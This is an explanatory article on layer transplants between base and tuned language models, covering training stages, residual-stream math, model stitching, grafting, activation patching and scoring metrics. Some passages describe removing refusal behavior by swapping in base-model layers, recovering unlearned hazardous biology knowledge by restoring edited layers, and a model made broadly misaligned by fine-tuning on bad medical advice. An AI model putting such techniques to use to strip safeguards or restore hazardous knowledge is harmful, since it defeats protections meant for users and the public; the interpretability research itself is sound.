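# Transplanting layers from a tuned language model into its base model

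## What are base models, tuned models and the layers they share?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers usually build one in two phases. They first train the network on trillions of tokens of general text, which produces a *base model*. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers then train it further, on much less data, to produce a *tuned model* that holds a conversation, follows instructions and turns down some requests. The two models share the same architecture, a stack of a few dozen layers, and differ only in the weights, which are the numbers inside those layers.

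Because the layers match, a researcher can copy layers 10 to 20 of the tuned model over layers 10 to 20 of the base model and run the hybrid without further training. If the hybrid now follows instructions, the copied layers were enough to produce that behavior in the base model. Researchers use such transplants to find which layers a trained behavior depends on.

### How a base model becomes a tuned one

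Developers of open models often release only the finished weights. The Allen Institute for AI also releases weights from the intermediate stages of its Olmo models, which makes them convenient for this kind of research. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage for one generation of these models. Pretraining uses as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. A shorter "midtraining" stage adds 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and a last stage lets the model handle longer texts. The result is the base model. For the version with 32 billion weights, these stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs. Turning that base model into one that reasons step by step and answers requests took about nine more days, including repeated trial runs.

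Those nine days covered three stages, and most current tuned models have gone through some version of them. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with good answers, with the same next-token objective as before. This can take very little data. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which 1,000 curated examples were enough to turn a base model into a capable instruction follower.

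The next stage is preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Each update makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The Olmo team uses a common form called direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate model to score answers.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-reward answers more likely. The rule can be simple. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models on competitive programming with a reward of 1 if the program passed every test whose input was shorter than a set length, and 0 otherwise.

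Each training stage starts from the weights that the previous stage produced. In an OLMo 2 model with one billion weights, SFT starts from the model at the end of midtraining, DPO from the final SFT model, and RL from the final DPO model, according to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). No stage adds, removes or reorders layers. Layer 12 of the tuned model is therefore layer 12 of the base model after further updates, and every weight in one model has a counterpart in the other. Models of different sizes don't match in this way. According to Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, OLMo 2 7B has 32 layers that work on vectors of 4,096 numbers, while the 13B model has 40 layers that work on vectors of 5,120, so a layer from one does not fit into the other.

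Some base models have also already been trained on instruction data. The Olmo 3 team included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining to prepare the model for later stages, and OLMo 2's midtraining pool contained 17 billion tokens of instruction data. A transplant between such checkpoints can therefore capture only what the later stages added.

Many fine-tuning runs use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix *W* and learns a correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices, making the tuned matrix *W* + *BA*. At rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix instead of nearly 17 million. Because *W* + *BA* has the same shape as *W*, layers tuned this way can go into the base model like any others.

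### Inside one layer

When text enters the model, a lookup table turns each token into a vector. From there on the model keeps one running vector per token position, and this is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads it and adds something to it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the work of layer $l$ as two updates:

$$Z'_l = Z_{l-1} + \text{Attn}_l(\text{Norm}(Z_{l-1}))$$

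$$Z_l = Z'_l + \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(Z'_l))$$

Here $Z_{l-1}$ is the residual stream as it arrives from the layer below, a table with one row per token position. The first step is to normalize each row, so that the layer works with inputs of a steady size. Most current models use RMSNorm for this. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale:

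$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}}$$

The attention part then moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weighted mix of information from that position and earlier ones, and the layer adds the result to the stream, which gives $Z'_l$. The second part, a feed-forward network or MLP, normalizes the updated stream again and processes each position separately. The layer adds that output to the stream too, which gives $Z_l$, the input to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

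Models differ in where they normalize. In OLMo 2 the normalization applies to what each part puts out, before the addition:

$$h = x + \text{RMSNorm}(\text{Attention}(x)), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h + \text{RMSNorm}(\text{MLP}(h))$$

(Walsh and colleagues print $x$ instead of $h$ inside the MLP, which looks like a typo.) Olmo 3 follows the same order, while Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, normalizes the inputs, as *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) notes. The difference matters little for a transplant, because a base model and its tuned version always share the same arrangement.

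Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the sum of everything the layers below have added. What a layer adds depends on the stream it receives. A tuned layer inside a base model receives a stream produced by base layers, which differs slightly from the one it received during tuning, so we can't be sure in advance that its output will still make sense.

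### Why not just look at which weights changed?

A transplant tests which layers of a tuned model are sufficient to produce its behavior when copied into an otherwise unchanged base model. Sun and colleagues run the same kind of test on much smaller parts, single attention heads and single MLP neurons.

There is a cheaper idea. Subtract the base weights from the tuned weights, layer by layer, and see where the difference is largest. The usual measure is the Frobenius distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, and computing it takes no prompts and no scoring. The trouble is that it measures how far the weights moved, and says nothing about what the movement did. An approximation that Sun and colleagues use for fast screening makes the gap plain. Let $F$ be any score for the behavior, and let $\Delta\theta_p$ be the change that tuning made to weight $p$. For small changes,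 copying a component $c$ from the tuned model into the base model shifts the score by about

$$\sum_{p \in c} \Delta\theta_p \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_p}$$

A weight comparison measures only the size of the first factor, not its sign, and leaves out the second factor. A small change can therefore affect a behavior more than a large one if the behavior depends more heavily on the weights involved, and changes within one layer can cancel out. The second factor also varies by behavior. Refusing a request and solving an equation have different derivatives with respect to the same weights, but a weight comparison gives a single ranking of layers for both. By itself, it can show little more than which layers did not change at all and so have nothing to transplant.

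Zheng and colleagues compared two versions of a 64-layer model that RL had produced from the same starting point. One was trained with a lenient reward that tested programs only on small inputs, and it wrote more programs that timed out. The weight difference between the versions was spread almost evenly across layers, with each layer from the third onward holding close to 1/64 of the total squared difference, but the difference in timeouts was concentrated in the middle layers. Exchanging the middle 32 layers reproduced the whole shift in timeouts or slightly overshot it, and eight layers near the center accounted for roughly half. Exchanging the first and last quarters of the network, whose weights differed about as much, had almost no effect. Both models were tuned, but the argument against inferring behavior from weight distances applies directly to comparing a tuned model with its base.

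Even when the weight changes peak in particular layers, those layers may not be the best ones to transplant. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, copied spans of layers from reasoning-trained models into instruction-tuned models built on the same base. They compared spans placed where the weights had changed most with spans of equal width placed where the layers' internal activity had shifted most in relation to the rest of the network. The weight-based choice gave lower mean accuracy in all 18 combinations of six models and three mathematics tests.

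Zhao and colleagues report something similar for SFT, though their evidence is weaker. In OLMo 2 13B, the weight change roughly doubled from the early layers to the last one. Replacing the last fifth of the base model's layers with SFT layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. Differences that small may be noise. The measured weight change also came from a separate fine-tuning run and covered only the attention matrices.

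Comparing internal activity instead of weights can show where two models differ, but it can't show on its own that the difference is enough to cause a change in behavior. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) examines a fine-tuned model whose activity diverged most from the original at the third layer from the end, a result that held up across reworded prompts and repeated training runs. The paper still classes the finding as correlational because it identifies a candidate location without proving causal sufficiency. Lee and colleagues needed transplants to show that the spans picked by their activity measure were useful.

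### Stitched vision networks and grafted weights

Researchers combined parts of two networks into one before chat models existed. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, asked whether two image-recognition networks with entirely different weights capture the same information. Training twice on the same data can give different weights, and it is hard to tell from the weights whether the networks capture different information. To test this, the researchers joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another and measured how well the "Franken-CNN" classified images.

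When the two networks were joined directly, the combined network got more than 99% of the images wrong. The networks did not number their features in the same way, so what one encodes in its fifth channel, the other may encode in its fortieth. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore trained a small linear map at the joint, a *stitching layer*, to convert one network's features into the other's. When the lower layers came from a second network trained on the same image collection, the error was 43% with the joint after the first convolutional layer, the same as for the intact network, and 50% with the joint after the fifth. When they came from a network trained to recognize places, the error was 65% with the joint after the fifth layer, which fits the idea that later layers are more specific to their task.

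Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used the method for a broader question: do all good networks end up with much the same internals, or does each succeed in its own way? They cut a network $A$ after layer $\ell$, replaced everything below the cut with the lower layers $r$ of another network, and defined the loss of the stitched model as

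$$\mathcal{L}_\ell(r;A) = \inf_{s \in S} \mathcal{L}(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ r)$$

where $s$ is the best translating map from a simple family $S$, usually linear ones. Subtracting the loss of the intact network $A$ gives the *stitching penalty*. For networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the penalty stayed within 3 percentage points of error, and within 5 when one network had learned from labeled images and the other mostly without labels. Better parts even helped: lower layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved one trained on 10,000. As a check that the map itself was not doing the work, the team stitched in an untrained network, and the penalty was high.

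A low penalty may be weak evidence of similarity. *Model Stitching* (2023) reports that a layer could be stitched with high accuracy into every earlier position of another network, although its authors had expected it to match one or two neighbors at most. A successful stitch may mean only that the information the upper layers need is still present and that a simple map can recover it.

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, brought the approach to language models and changed the question from similarity to location. After a model has learned a task by fine-tuning, where in the network is the new skill? They copied individual weights instead of layers and called it *grafting*. With $\gamma$ a mask that is 1 for each weight to copy and 0 for the rest, the grafted model is

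$$\bar{\theta} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

No map is needed, because fine-tuning started from the pretrained weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ to produce the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$. In RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, copying fewer than 8,500 fine-tuned weights (0.01% of the total) into the pretrained model recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. Choosing the weights that had changed most worked much worse for a set this small, though it gave the search for a better set a good starting point. After fine-tuning with AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, no set this small worked unless the training had included a penalty on moving weights away from their pretrained values.

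A layer transplant is the special case in which $\gamma$ is 1 for every weight in the chosen layers and 0 everywhere else. This is far coarser than selecting 8,500 weights, but it requires no learning on the task. Both older methods do, and that learning could account for part of what the resulting model can do. The stitching layer is trained, and so, in effect, is the mask, because Panigrahi and colleagues chose it by minimizing the task loss. When whole layers are copied at a depth fixed in advance, whatever the hybrid can do comes from the two sets of weights.

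## How is a layer transplant built and scored?

A layer transplant copies a chosen set of layers, $S$, from one model (the donor) into another (the host), producing a hybrid. Researchers then run the base model, the tuned model and the hybrid on the same prompts and score all three the same way. This procedure leaves several choices open, some of which can change the result.

One such choice is the pair of models, which ideally differ only in the training under study. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, studied refusal in two pairs. In the first, the host could already reason step by step and the donor had additional safety training, so a transplant carries little besides safety training. In the second, the host was the plain base model Llama-3.1-8B and the donor, by their description, came from its instruction-tuned version, so a transplant also carries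 general instruction training.

Papers also number layers differently. Zong and colleagues count from 0, while Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, count from 1, so "layer 8" is the ninth layer in the first paper and the eighth in the second.

### The weights outside the layers

Three parts of a model belong to no layer: the embedding table that turns tokens into vectors, the final normalization, and the output head that turns the last vector into token scores. *LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that MergeKit, a popular tool for assembling models from other models' layers, keeps the base model's versions of all three. A hybrid built this way isn't quite the tuned model even when all its layers are tuned. In smaller models the output head is often the same matrix as the embedding table, so choosing one means choosing the other.

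Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, instead took the embedding table from the model that supplied the lower layers, and the final normalization and output head from the model that supplied the upper ones. To see how much these parts mattered, Laubrock also built the two extreme hybrids. The first combined one model's embedding table with all of the other model's layers. The second combined all of one model's layers with the other model's final normalization and output head. The score was *d′*, which measures how well a model's answers separate two classes of text (0 means not at all). In 15 of 16 cases, *d′* stayed within 0.05 of the intact model's value, and the largest difference was 0.12.

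*Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) gives every hybrid the tuned model's final normalization and output head, because a head that changed along with the upper layers could account for part of the change in score. Using the base model's normalization and head instead changed the main result, an average over five model pairs, only slightly, from 1.680 to 1.704 logits. A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts it into a probability.

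The embedding table may matter more when the prompt uses a chat template, the fixed wrapper of tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends for a tuned model. Those tokens may have been rare in the base model's pretraining data. The template can also change what each intact model does, so all three models need the same prompt format. Sharma and Trivedi use the host's template for their refusal tests. Laubrock gives every model the same plain prompt, and treats comparisons between a base model with a plain prompt and a tuned model in its template as confounded, because they mix the effect of training with the effect of the format. However, a plain prompt differs from the format the tuned model was trained on, so it could understate what tuning did.

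### From scores to shares

The score can be any number that tuning changes. The kind that takes the least computation comes directly from the next-token probabilities. Laubrock asks models whether a human or an AI wrote a text, takes the difference in log probability between the two answer words, and averages it over both orders of the answer options. If the two words together get less than 30% of a model's probability, Laubrock excludes the result from the statistical comparisons.

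Letting the hybrid write freely is closer to how people use models, but the text then has to be judged. Zong and colleagues read every answer themselves. Sharma and Trivedi have another language model label each reply as a refusal, as compliant or as degenerate. The degenerate label covers empty replies, loops, gibberish and echoes of the prompt.

The score can depend heavily on whether degenerate replies are counted. In one of Sharma and Trivedi's tests, base computation replaced the first ten layers of Llama 2 7B's chat version. The hybrid refused 28% of harmful requests, complied with 34% and produced degenerate text for the other 38%. Excluding the degenerate replies raises the refusal rate to 45%. The intact chat model refused 97%. If the base model never refused, the swap removed about 70% of the behavior counting all replies, or a little over half counting only usable ones. Sharma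 and Trivedi report the rate among usable replies alongside the degenerate share, and leave a layer off the plot if fewer than 20 of its 100 replies are usable.

Raw scores are hard to compare across models, so it helps to express them as a share of the gap between base and tuned. Write $F(S)$ for the score of the base model with tuned layers in $S$. The *recovered share* is

$$R(S) = \frac{F(S) - F_{\text{base}}}{F_{\text{tuned}} - F_{\text{base}}}$$

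$R$ is 0 if the hybrid scores like the base model and 1 if it scores like the tuned one. Laubrock notes that it can fall outside that range when the hybrid scores above or below both. If tuning hardly changed the score, the denominator is close to zero and $R$ is mostly noise. With 100 prompts, the 95% interval around a single rate can reach 10 percentage points either way, so a gap of five points is too small to give a reliable $R$. Laubrock ran transplants only where tuning had changed the answers substantially.

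Zong and colleagues got a large gap between the two models by keeping only harmful prompts that the tuned model refused and the base model answered, up to 30 per test set. On those prompts the base model scores 0 and the tuned model 1, so $R$ is the hybrid's refusal rate. The filter makes the results easy to read, but they don't indicate how often the two models differ on unfiltered prompts.

Restoration runs the other way. The tuned model is now the host, and base layers go back into $S$. The *share lost* is

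$$L(S) = \frac{F_{\text{tuned}} - F_{\text{restored}}(S)}{F_{\text{tuned}} - F_{\text{base}}}$$

A tuned model with base layers in $S$ is the same network as a base model with tuned layers everywhere except $S$, provided that the embeddings, final normalization and output head come from the same checkpoint in both. Writing $S^c$ for all the layers outside $S$, this gives

$$L(S) = 1 - R(S^c)$$

So restoring a set of layers measures how well the tuned model's *other* layers perform without them. $L(S)$ need not equal $R(S)$, and in real models the two can differ widely, as a later section shows.

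### Choosing which layers to copy

A 32-layer model has more than four billion possible sets of layers, so every study tests a small selection.

| Choice of $S$ in a 32-layer model | Hybrids to run | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | 32 | Layers that work only together |
| A sliding window of eight layers | 25 | Cooperating layers too far apart for one window |
| The first *n* layers, or the last *n* | 31 for each | Which of the copied layers matter |
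| Greedy addition of eight four-layer blocks | 36 | Blocks that do nothing until a partner is present |
| Only the MLP weights, or only attention, at all depths | 2 | The depth at which the behavior arises |

A transplant can have little effect until the window is wide enough. When Sharma and Trivedi put windows of one, two or four base layers into Llama 2's chat version, it still refused at least 94% of harmful requests, wherever the window was. A window of eight layers, from layer 3 to layer 10, cut refusals to 33%.

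Greedy addition starts from the base model, tries each remaining block, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats. Zong and colleagues used it to rank blocks of MLP weights for refusal. It takes much less compute than trying every combination, which for eight blocks means 256 hybrids, but it never removes an early pick, even if a later one makes it useless.

A transplant can also copy only the MLP weights or only the attention weights, across all layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP part of a layer has about four times as many weights as the attention part, so a larger effect from the MLPs may partly reflect their size. It is also unclear where the normalization weights belong. Laubrock moves each part together with its normalization, while Zong and colleagues list only the large projection matrices among the weights they replace.

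### A four-layer example

Suppose that a model has four layers and that the test consists of 100 prompts, each requesting an answer in a certain format. The base model uses the right format 10 times and the tuned model 90 times. These invented numbers cover all 16 possible hybrids:

| Tuned layers in the hybrid | Correct formats | $R(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None, or any of 1 and 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 2, with or without 1 and 4 | 18 | 0.1 |
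| 3, with or without 1 and 4 | 18 | 0.1 |
| 2 and 3 | 82 | 0.9 |
| 2 and 3, plus either 1 or 4 | 86 | 0.95 |
| All four | 90 | 1 |

If layers 2 and 3 contributed independently, they would recover 0.2 together. They recover 0.9. The difference is their *interaction*:

$$I = R(\{2,3\}) - R(\{2\}) - R(\{3\}) = 0.9 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.7$$

Most of the effect appears only when both layers are present, which makes the result *non-additive*. Zhou applies the same subtraction to the early and late halves of real models, discussed in a later section.

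Copying one layer at a time would give at most 0.1 here, which might suggest that the behavior has no particular location. Copying the first one, two, three and four layers gives 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 1, with the jump when layer 3 is added. Copying from the top down gives the same four numbers, but the jump comes when layer 2 is added, so each curve alone would point to a different single layer.

Restoring layer 2, by putting the base model's version back into the tuned model, lowers the score from 90 to 18, a share lost of 0.9. Restoring layer 3 instead has the same effect, while restoring layer 1 or layer 4 gives a share lost of only 0.05. Restoring layers 2 and 3 together gives a share lost of 1.

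A set of layers is *sufficient* for a behavior if inserting it recovers nearly all of the gap, so $R(S)$ is close to 1. It is *necessary* if restoring it loses nearly all of the gap, so $L(S)$ is close to 1. Layer 2 is necessary but far from sufficient, while layers 2 and 3 together are both necessary and sufficient. A behavior should be called *located* in a set of layers only if the set is both sufficient and necessary and no smaller part of it is both. By that standard, the change in formatting is located in layers 2 and 3 jointly and in neither of them separately.

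If layers 2 and 3 instead each recover 0.9 alone and 0.9 together, the interaction is −0.9. Each layer is sufficient without the other, so neither is necessary. Someone who inserted only layer 2 would see 0.9 and might well wrongly conclude that the behavior is located only in that layer.

In real models, a transplant may need to include several layers to work. Sharma and Trivedi examined a model whose developers had edited three layers to make it forget hazardous biology. Restoring any one of those layers brought back much of the knowledge, but the original model forgot it only when it received all three edited layers.

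Part of an interaction can come from the scale used for the score. Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success, are a common alternative to percentages. In the table, layer 2 or 3 alone adds 0.7 to the log-odds of a correct format and the pair adds 3.7, so the interaction remains on this scale. In a hypothetical case, the base model succeeds 0.14% of the time, either layer alone raises that to 10%, and the pair raises it to 90%. Each layer then adds about 4.4 to the log-odds and the pair adds about 8.8, so there is no interaction on this scale. The two layers contribute independently, but only their combined effect is large enough to cross a threshold. Percentages alone can't distinguish this case from one where one layer supplies something the other needs.

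Sun and colleagues note that even a clean result locates only the difference between the two models. If the base model already has most of the mechanism for a behavior and tuning only activates it, a transplant locates what activates that mechanism, not the mechanism itself.

### Copying weights or copying states

A hybrid with the donor's layers 1 to $n$ under the host's remaining layers can also be produced by running both models side by side and overwriting the host's residual stream at depth $n$ with the donor's, at every position and for every new token. The result is the same because layer $n+1$ receives only the residual stream at depth $n$ and computes its attention from that stream as well. Sharma and Trivedi use this method, usually with a base model as donor and a tuned model as host, which makes it a restoration of the first $n$ layers. Overwriting internal states like this is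 called *activation patching*, and Laubrock describes model stitching as the special case that covers all positions.

The equivalence holds under two conditions. The hybrid must use the donor's embeddings, because the donor's stream starts from them. The host's upper layers must also recompute attention from the new stream instead of reusing stored results from the host's own run. Zhou recomputes the whole sequence for each hybrid. To check the code, Zhou patched a model's states back into the same model, which reproduced its output exactly.

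Sharma and Trivedi point out that a reversal at depth $n$ has two possible explanations. Tuning may have made its important changes in layers 1 to $n$, or the tuned layers above may be unable to overcome a base-model state. Showing that the behavior is localized in the lower layers also requires putting tuned layers 1 to $n$ under the base model's upper layers and seeing the behavior appear.

Patching only the prompt is a different test, because the host's own lower layers then process every token of the reply. The donor's states can influence the reply only through attention in the layers above $n$. The deeper the patch, the fewer of these layers remain. A patch after the last layer leaves none, so it can affect only the first token of the reply.

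Sharma and Trivedi compared patching every position with patching only the prompt. With base states at every position, Llama 2's chat version refused only 3% of harmful requests once the patch reached layer 15, but it kept refusing at every depth when only the prompt was patched. They also tested a model made broadly misaligned by training on bad medical advice, patching in states from the original model. For patches up to about 65% of the model's depth, patching only the prompt worked as well as patching every position. Beyond that, the misalignment returned, as one would expect if too few layers remained to use the patched prompt.

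### Switching weights from token to token

A layer transplant uses the same mixture of weights for every token. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, let the mixture change along the text. For a component $c$, such as one weight matrix in one layer, and a token position $t$, the weights are

$$\tilde\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases}\theta_c^{\text{tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1\\ \theta_c^{\text{base}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0\end{cases}$$

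The model processes one token at a time. Before each token, the program swaps in the tuned weights that $\gamma$ selects. It then runs the token through the network, stores the token's attention keys and values for later tokens, and restores the base weights.

Activation patching overwrites a state and so erases the results of earlier computation stored there, which makes it hard to tell whether a component retrieves information or only passes it along. Layer transplants address this weakness by changing the weights instead, which leaves the incoming stream intact and changes only how the model processes it.

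Nief and colleagues studied how a model retrieves facts it learned in fine-tuning. They trained four small models on about 10,000 short texts about invented films, then gave them an opening such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and checked whether the right co-star was among the five most probable next tokens. Using the tuned weights only at the tokens of the first actor's name and the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy. Using them at all the other tokens instead gave accuracy near zero, about the same as the pretrained model.

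They interpret this as two routes to the fact. In "enrichment", tuned weights can add the co-star to the stream at the name, and base weights can read it out later. In "recall", tuned weights at the last token can look the fact up from a name that base weights processed. One route was enough for some models and sentences, while others required both, much like layers 2 and 3 in the example. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

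A model trained on "A starred with B" often can't complete "B starred with". Nief and colleagues used this to test which weights at the last token recall a fact. Their host was trained on only one order of the names, so it had learned the sentence pattern but not the reverse fact, and their donor was trained on both orders. In Gemma and Llama 3, most of the accuracy came back when they copied, at the last token only, the MLPs in the last quarter of the network and the matrix through which attention writes its output. The other attention weights made little difference, as long as the host already knew the pattern.

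Using the fine-tuned output head instead of the pretrained one did not change the overall pattern, but it raised accuracy when only the name tokens had tuned weights. The two-place result also held when the team trained Gemma on Wikipedia articles about twenty recent films, though each route alone was weaker there. These results concern single facts in models of at most about three billion weights, and a habit such as refusing or following a format might not divide as clearly between two positions.

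## Why can layers from two models run together?

In a hybrid, the first layer above the boundary receives a residual stream from a different model, which it was not trained to process. When Lenc and Vedaldi directly joined two independently trained vision networks, the combined network misclassified almost every image. Hybrids of a base model and its tuned version, however, usually produce ordinary sentences.

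Tuning changes the stream only slightly for some states in some models, but clearly changes it more in others, so small changes can only partly explain why the layers run together. A better explanation is that the tuned model also inherits the base model's coordinates, meaning what each direction in the stream stands for, and most of the base model's way of processing them.

### What follows if the difference is small

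Let $h_B$ be the base model's residual stream at the boundary and $h_T$ the tuned model's stream at the same depth, for the same prompt. Write the second as the first plus a difference, $h_T = h_B + d$. Now put tuned layers below the boundary and base layers above it. The next layer adds an update $f_B(h)$ to whatever stream $h$ it receives, and to first order its output is

$$h_T + f_B(h_T) \approx \big[h_B + f_B(h_B)\big] + (I + J)\,d$$

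where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f_B$ at $h_B$ and $I$ is the identity. The bracket is exactly the stream that the intact base model would have at this depth. The rest is the difference, which the residual connection carries upward unchanged (the $I$ part) and to which the layer adds its own response (the $J$ part). Each later layer repeats the step. The hybrid therefore computes what the base model computes, plus a transformed copy of $d$, and any new behavior has to come from that copy.

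The hybrid should work if the derivatives are nearly the same at $h_B$ and $h_T$ and the difference doesn't grow too much as it passes through the layers above. The first condition is needed because the expansion leaves out terms of order $|d|^2$. As for the second, over 16 layers a difference that grows by 5% per layer roughly doubles, while one that grows by 30% per layer becomes about 67 times as large. For base layers below tuned ones, the argument is the same with the two models swapped and $-d$ in place of $d$.

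The first condition is easier to meet in models that normalize each layer's input, because the size of $d$ matters only relative to the size of the state. Any part of $d$ parallel to the state changes only the state's length, and RMSNorm removes that change before the layer does anything else. More generally, $Jd$ can be small even when $d$ is large, if the upper layers hardly respond to changes in the direction of $d$.

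### How similar are the states?

Laubrock measured the similarity of base and tuned states with *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). To compute it, run $N$ texts through both models and stack the states at one layer as the rows of a matrix, one matrix per model. Subtract the average row from each, which gives $H_B$ and $H_T$. The products $K_B = H_B H_B^\top$ and $K_T = H_T H_T^\top$ then hold a similarity for every pair of texts, and

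$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{tr}(K_B K_T)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(K_B^2)\,\text{tr}(K_T^2)}}$$

CKA is 1 if both models arrange the texts in the same way, apart from a rotation and an overall change of scale.

CKA was between 0.97 and 0.999 for the states at the texts' tokens, across the layers of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, an open Swiss model. It ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 at the position from which the model generates its answer, with medians between 0.65 and 0.85. Tuning had changed the residual stream very little at the text tokens and much more at the answer position.

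The values near 1 are weaker evidence than they look. Laubrock warns that this form of CKA is biased upward when there are few texts and many dimensions, here 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions. Two unrelated sets of 238 random vectors with 4,096 independent entries score about 0.945. Real states vary mostly along far fewer directions, which reduces the bias, but 0.97 still doesn't mean "97% the same". The contrast between text positions and the answer position is more convincing because both positions are measured with the same texts and number of dimensions.

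Similarity isn't always high at text positions either. In Gemma 3, Google's open model, CKA at these positions had medians around 0.8 but fell as low as 0.42. At the answer position, the medians were only 0.20 to 0.31.

The similarity between the two models' states also depends on depth. Zhao and colleagues compared the base and SFT versions of the 64-layer OLMo 2 32B, averaging each input's states over its tokens. CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then dropped to about 0.94 in the last layer. They also measured the distance between the two models' average states, which CKA doesn't measure because it subtracts the averages. That distance was below 1 for most of the network and rose above 12 within the last five layers. The states also become much larger near the top, so part of this rise may only reflect the larger scale.

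The difference between the two models is therefore larger at a late boundary, but fewer layers remain in which an error can grow. Swaps between language experts and mathematics experts sometimes use buffer layers to make the transition less abrupt, as a later section describes.

Similar states are useful only if the hybrids work, so Laubrock measured the hybrids' *perplexity*, the exponential of a model's average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 6 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. On 40 texts, the hybrids scored between 6.0 and 6.7 for Apertus and between 8.2 and 9.4 for OLMo 2, wherever the boundary was. The worst hybrid was only 12% above the best for Apertus and 15% for OLMo 2. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, so a low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a hybrid can write a sensible reply.

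The hybrids also kept an ability that tuning had barely changed. When judging whether factual statements were true, they scored within 0.08 *d′* of the range between their parents (*d′* measures how well a model separates two classes and is unrelated to the difference $d$). Results were less consistent for judgments that tuning did change, and some hybrids scored outside their parents' range, as a later section discusses.

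### Differences as large as the state itself

Sharma and Trivedi measured $d$ directly and found that it is large. In Llama 2 7B, its length was 1.02 times that of the state at a quarter of the model's depth, 1.19 times at half depth and 1.56 times at three quarters. In Qwen2.5 7B, the ratio was between 0.75 and 0.79 at all three depths. If the base and tuned states have the same length, a ratio of 1.02 puts them about 60 degrees apart. An expansion that drops terms of order $|d|^2$ should not work at that distance.

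Sharma and Trivedi's hybrids still mostly ran. The experiment covered six pairs of base and tuned models: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 13B, and Tülu 3 8B, an SFT model built on Llama 3.1. Each hybrid had base layers below a boundary and tuned layers above it. Sharma and Trivedi moved the boundary up through the network and collected answers to 100 harmful requests at each depth they tested. In five of the six pairs, at most 10% of all replies were degenerate. In Llama 2 7B, 52% were, and nearly all of those came from hybrids with the boundary above about 30% of the model's depth.

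Llama 2 may be the exception because its difference $d$ is the larger of the two above, which would fit the first-order account. The prompt format could also explain it. All prompts used the tuned model's chat template, so the broken text could be the base model's own response to an unfamiliar format rather than the result of a clash between the layers.

To see how a hybrid can run despite a large $d$, it helps to expand around the other model. Let $G_B$ and $G_T$ be everything above the boundary, with base and tuned weights. For base states under tuned layers,

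$$G_T(h_B) \approx G_B(h_B) + \sum_p \Delta\theta_p \, \frac{\partial G}{\partial \theta_p}(h_B)$$

where $\Delta\theta_p$ is the change that tuning made to weight $p$ in the upper layers. The first term is the output of the intact base model, and $d$ does not appear at all. The hybrid should run if tuning changed only moderately what the upper layers do *with base states*, however far the tuned model's own states have moved.

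If this version is right, the hybrid should act much like the base model, even with many tuned layers still running. Sharma and Trivedi found this pattern and call it *representational inertia*. They compared the hybrid's next-token probabilities with those of both parents using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows the more they differ.

| Tuned model | Base layers below the boundary | KL to base model | KL to tuned model |
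|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat (32 layers) | 8 | 1.35 | 0.40 |
| | 10 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| | 15 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| | 30 | 0.16 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (28 layers) | 13 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| | 21 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT (32 layers) | 15 | 0.43 | 1.01 |
| | 28 | 0.04 | 1.35 |

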